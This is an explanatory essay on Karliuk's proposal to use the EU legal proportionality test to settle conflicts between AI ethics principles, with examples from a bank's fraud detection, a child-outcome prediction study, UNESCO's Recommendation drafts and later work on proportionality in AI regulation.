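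## Proportionality as a way to settle conflicts between AI ethics principles

By 2019, governments, companies and international bodies had published dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared 84 of them that year in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. Most included transparency, fairness, privacy, responsibility and the avoidance of harm, but they differed in how they defined these principles and which ones they prioritized.

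The order matters because the principles conflict. A bank that recognises customers by their voice could catch more impostors if it also scanned their faces. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues use this example in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024), and suppose that the face data would make the system 10% more accurate but reduce privacy. A list of principles that includes both accuracy and privacy doesn't help the bank choose.

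Karliuk's *Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) proposes using proportionality, which EU lawyers have applied for half a century, to choose between conflicting AI ethics principles. It is a six-page commentary in the journal *AI and Ethics*. The full text is behind a paywall, but the public abstract, notes and references outline the argument.

### The legal test

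Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must suit a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim justifies. Karliuk cites *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970), an early ECJ case on the subject. A German company had paid a deposit for a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize meal. It exported only part of that amount before the licence expired, so the authorities kept about 17,000 marks of the deposit. The company complained that this was disproportionate, and a Frankfurt court asked the ECJ for a preliminary ruling.

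The company lost, but the ECJ considered whether a milder measure would have worked. It decided that if exporters reported their unused licences afterwards, officials wouldn't have reliable figures on trade, and that fines would be cumbersome to impose and collect. Proportionality is now part of the EU treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Lawyers usually check that the aim is legitimate and then split the rest of the test into three steps. For the bank, these would be:

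- **Suitability:** would scanning faces actually reduce fraud?
- **Necessity:** would something less intrusive, such as a passcode, reduce it just as much?
- **Balancing:** if not, is the reduction in fraud worth the loss of privacy?

Judges apply the steps in order and stop if a measure fails one. They therefore weigh one value against another only if the measure has passed the earlier, easier steps.

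The details are still in dispute. *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025), an article on the European Law Blog, discusses whether necessity is about less intrusive means or the least intrusive means. The difference could matter a lot for AI, because a developer can compare a model with a few alternatives but not with every model that anyone might build.

### Karliuk's version

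In the abstract, Karliuk lists tests of necessity, desirability and suitability, without defining them. Desirability is not one of the usual steps in a legal proportionality test. It probably corresponds to balancing, which means judging whether the result justifies what is sacrificed for it.

Karliuk also argues that some conflicts between principles are false dichotomies. The abstract gives no example, but a common one is the choice between an accurate model and one that people can understand. If a simple model is as accurate as a complicated one, the developer doesn't have to choose. The necessity test should identify such cases, because it requires the developer to look for an alternative before compromising a principle.

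Another concern is the side effects of the dominant AI methods, especially on the environment. Courts normally hear from someone whose rights a measure restricts, but the harm from a model's emissions doesn't fall on any single person. A proportionality test would at least require developers to count those emissions.

The carbon emissions from developing AI are hard to measure, though. Strubell and colleagues (2019), whom Karliuk cites, estimated that one intensive search for a better language model design had emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Researchers at Google, which had run the search, later estimated that this figure was 88 times too high. An error of that size could easily change the result of a proportionality test.

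Karliuk also cites work on more efficient methods, such as training models with less precise numbers. In one of the cited works, OpenAI found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months since 2012. If methods improve that quickly, a model that passes the necessity test one year might fail it the next.

Karliuk also suggests that the test could apply to the decision whether to use AI at all for a particular purpose. A developer would then have to compare the model with other models and with options such as a questionnaire or a trained official.

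### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Karliuk cites a 2020 MIT Technology Review news report about a study that makes a good test case. The study, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020), used data on 4,242 American families whom researchers had followed since the birth of a child around 2000.

The study was a competition between 160 teams. Each team received almost 13,000 variables about the families, covering birth to age nine, and the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The teams then predicted six outcomes for the rest: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

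Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

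The teams did this work in 2017, so the scores are weak evidence about current AI. Still, better algorithms might not have helped much. The teams tended to make errors on the same families whatever technique they used, which suggests that the cause was the data or chance.

Karliuk's abstract doesn't mention the study, so this application of the tests is not Karliuk's. Suppose a city wants to give extra help to children who are likely to struggle at school, and can use either the best competition entry or the four-variable model. Both are barely suitable, since a score of 0.2 means many wrong guesses about individual children. The competition entry fails on necessity, because the simple model does nearly as well with far less personal data, and a parent could check how the simple model works. The city would therefore give up little, if any, accuracy by choosing the model that better protects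 privacy.

The simple model could still fail on desirability, because it uses the mother's race and marital status. That might be a reason not to use a model at all. The city could offer help to every child at certain schools, or ask teachers who needs it.

The result also depends on how the city describes its aim. The simple model is good enough if the aim is to help struggling children, but the complicated model is necessary if the aim is to make the most accurate predictions possible, because nothing simpler quite matches its accuracy. Developers could get almost any model through the necessity test by describing the aim narrowly enough.

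### UNESCO's "Proportionality and Do No Harm"

The UNESCO Recommendation has its own principle called "Proportionality and Do No Harm". Karliuk writes in a note that the commentary is not an interpretation of that principle. He also leaves out "do no harm" because he considers it a distinct but related principle, though he accepts that it can guide the balancing of other principles.

UNESCO's principle changed a good deal during drafting. The *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics*, dated 15 May 2020, called it simply "Proportionality". The *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, from around September 2020, added "do no harm" and a requirement for "rigorous scientific foundations".

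Government-nominated experts then negotiated the text in April and June 2021. About 300 participants represented 102 member states and 49 observers, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). Member states adopted the text that November with the same conditions as in UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which is dated the last day of the talks.

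| Version | What needs justifying | Relation to the aim | Effect on UNESCO's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | The choice of AI method | "desirable and proportional to achieve a given aim" | No "excessive negative infringement" |
| Around September 2020 | The choice of AI method | "desirable and proportional to achieve a given legitimate aim" | No "negative infringement" |
| June and November 2021 | The choice to use AI, and the choice of method | "appropriate and proportional to achieve a given legitimate aim" | No infringement, and no violation or abuse of human rights |

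The May 2020 wording on values was the closest to the legal test because it banned only excessive infringement. Without the word "excessive", the condition seems to ban all infringement and, taken literally, could rule out any system that uses a lot of electricity, since a flourishing environment is one of the values.

Paragraph 11 of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (adopted text, published 2022) accepts that values and principles may conflict, and calls for a case-by-case assessment that takes account of proportionality. It allows even human rights to be limited if the limits are lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate. It would be strange to protect the other values more strictly than human rights, so that can't be the intention.

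The text UNESCO adopted does not allow balancing for some uses of AI. It rules out social scoring and mass surveillance, and it requires a human to make the final decision when that decision may have irreversible effects or be a matter of life and death.

The drafts overlap with Karliuk's commentary in two places. The 2020 drafts have the word "desirable", and the 2021 text extends the test from AI methods to the use of AI itself. The overlap alone doesn't show that Karliuk helped with the drafting. UNESCO had asked its expert group to write the first draft "collectively", according to a background paper for the group, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

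UNESCO has since made the principle part of a practical tool, the *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023). Its section on "Proportionality Screening and Do No Harm" comes right after the project description and before the sections on who will govern the project.

### Values without a common scale

Critics of balancing argue that some values can't be compared. The American judge Antonin Scalia likened balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

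One reply comes from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, whom Karliuk cites. Alexy's formula scores how seriously the decision affects each side of a conflict: 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. It multiplies this score by the principle's general importance and by the reliability of the evidence, which is 1 at best and can fall to 1/2 or 1/4. The side with the higher product wins.

Suppose the city's complicated model is certain to cause a moderate loss of privacy. If both principles are equally important in general, privacy scores 2 × 1 = 2. Helping struggling children is a serious interest, but the predictions are weak, so it scores 4 × 1/4 = 1 and privacy takes priority. If an official rates the evidence at 1/2, the scores are equal. The formula makes people state their assumptions and rightly discounts benefits that rest on poor evidence, but somebody still has to choose the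 numbers, and a small change can alter the result.

Kai Möller, another scholar on Karliuk's list, defends a looser kind of balancing, in which judges reason about what matters in a case without trying to measure it. Francisco Urbina objected that this leaves judges without legal guidance. The objection is probably more serious for AI developers than for judges, because developers have no case law to rely on.

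Scholars also disagree about which interests should be weighed. Some contributors to *Essays on Freedom and Proportionality* argue that proportionality implies a "right to everything", while others would replace that idea with a notion of freedom already limited by other people's reasonable interests. If there is a right to everything, a company's wish to use a larger model might count for something even before anyone has shown that using it does some good.

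The best reply to the problem of comparison is that the earlier steps often make the comparison unnecessary. The city could reject the complicated model without deciding how much privacy is worth, because the alternative was almost as good. But if nothing else works as well as scanning faces, the bank has to decide how much fraud to accept for the sake of privacy.

### Companies as judges

A court is independent of the government whose measure it reviews, it gives public reasons, and its rulings can often be appealed. A company that tests its own AI system is judging its own case, and might do so in private.

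Even well-meaning developers may reach different results. Sanderson and colleagues point out that one team might try to maximise total benefit while another prioritises the people who are worst off. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, found that the US Defense Department's guidance offered no specific help with conflicts between principles, which left the decision to staff who might lack the expertise.

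Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, propose giving the job to an independent ethics board that would include technical, legal and military experts, technology providers and representatives of civil society. The board would set criteria for balancing the principles in each context and look for a result that everyone involved could accept as fair. This deals with the conflict of interest, but a small company could hardly convene such a board for every product, and the members might not agree.

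Private control matters most where companies provide public services. A text published by the Socio-Legal Studies Association gives the example of schools, where technology justified as suitable and necessary has led to a debate about the surveillance of children.

EU data protection law already relies on companies to do some balancing. A company can sometimes use personal data without consent if its legitimate interests outweigh the interests and rights of the people concerned. The company makes the first assessment, but people can complain to a regulator and go to court. Karliuk's test would be more convincing if people could challenge a company's assessment in a similar way, because otherwise the company could write up a decision it had already made and call it proportionate.

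### Later work on proportionality and AI

*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, February 2026) applies proportionality to the safety tests that regulators might require under the EU's AI Act. *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the paper, describes a three-step framework that starts with suitability. The framework weighs what a test reveals about risk against its burden on the developer, including computing costs and delays to a model's release.

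This is closer to the 1970 maize case than to Karliuk's proposal, because it protects businesses from excessive demands by public authorities, whereas Karliuk's test places demands on businesses. The two could conflict if a developer argued that having to justify every choice of method was itself disproportionate.

ForHumanity's *BOK Proportionality Study* (2025) is closer to Karliuk's idea. It applies proportionality to AI systems, which should not go beyond what is "strictly required" for legitimate and ethically defensible objectives. It cites the UNESCO Recommendation as early guidance. Neither this study nor the paper on risk evaluations shows any sign of drawing on Karliuk's commentary.

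Sanderson and colleagues cite Karliuk's work in a survey of five approaches to conflicts between AI principles. One approach comes from medical ethics and sets six conditions for overriding a principle. The first is that the principle that prevails must have a stronger justification, which they say could come from proportionality, maximising total benefit or helping the worst-off.

That makes proportionality look more optional than it is. The other conditions include a realistic chance of success, the lack of a morally preferable alternative, and the smallest possible infringement. These resemble the suitability and necessity steps of a proportionality test, so a developer who met all six conditions would have done most of the test anyway.
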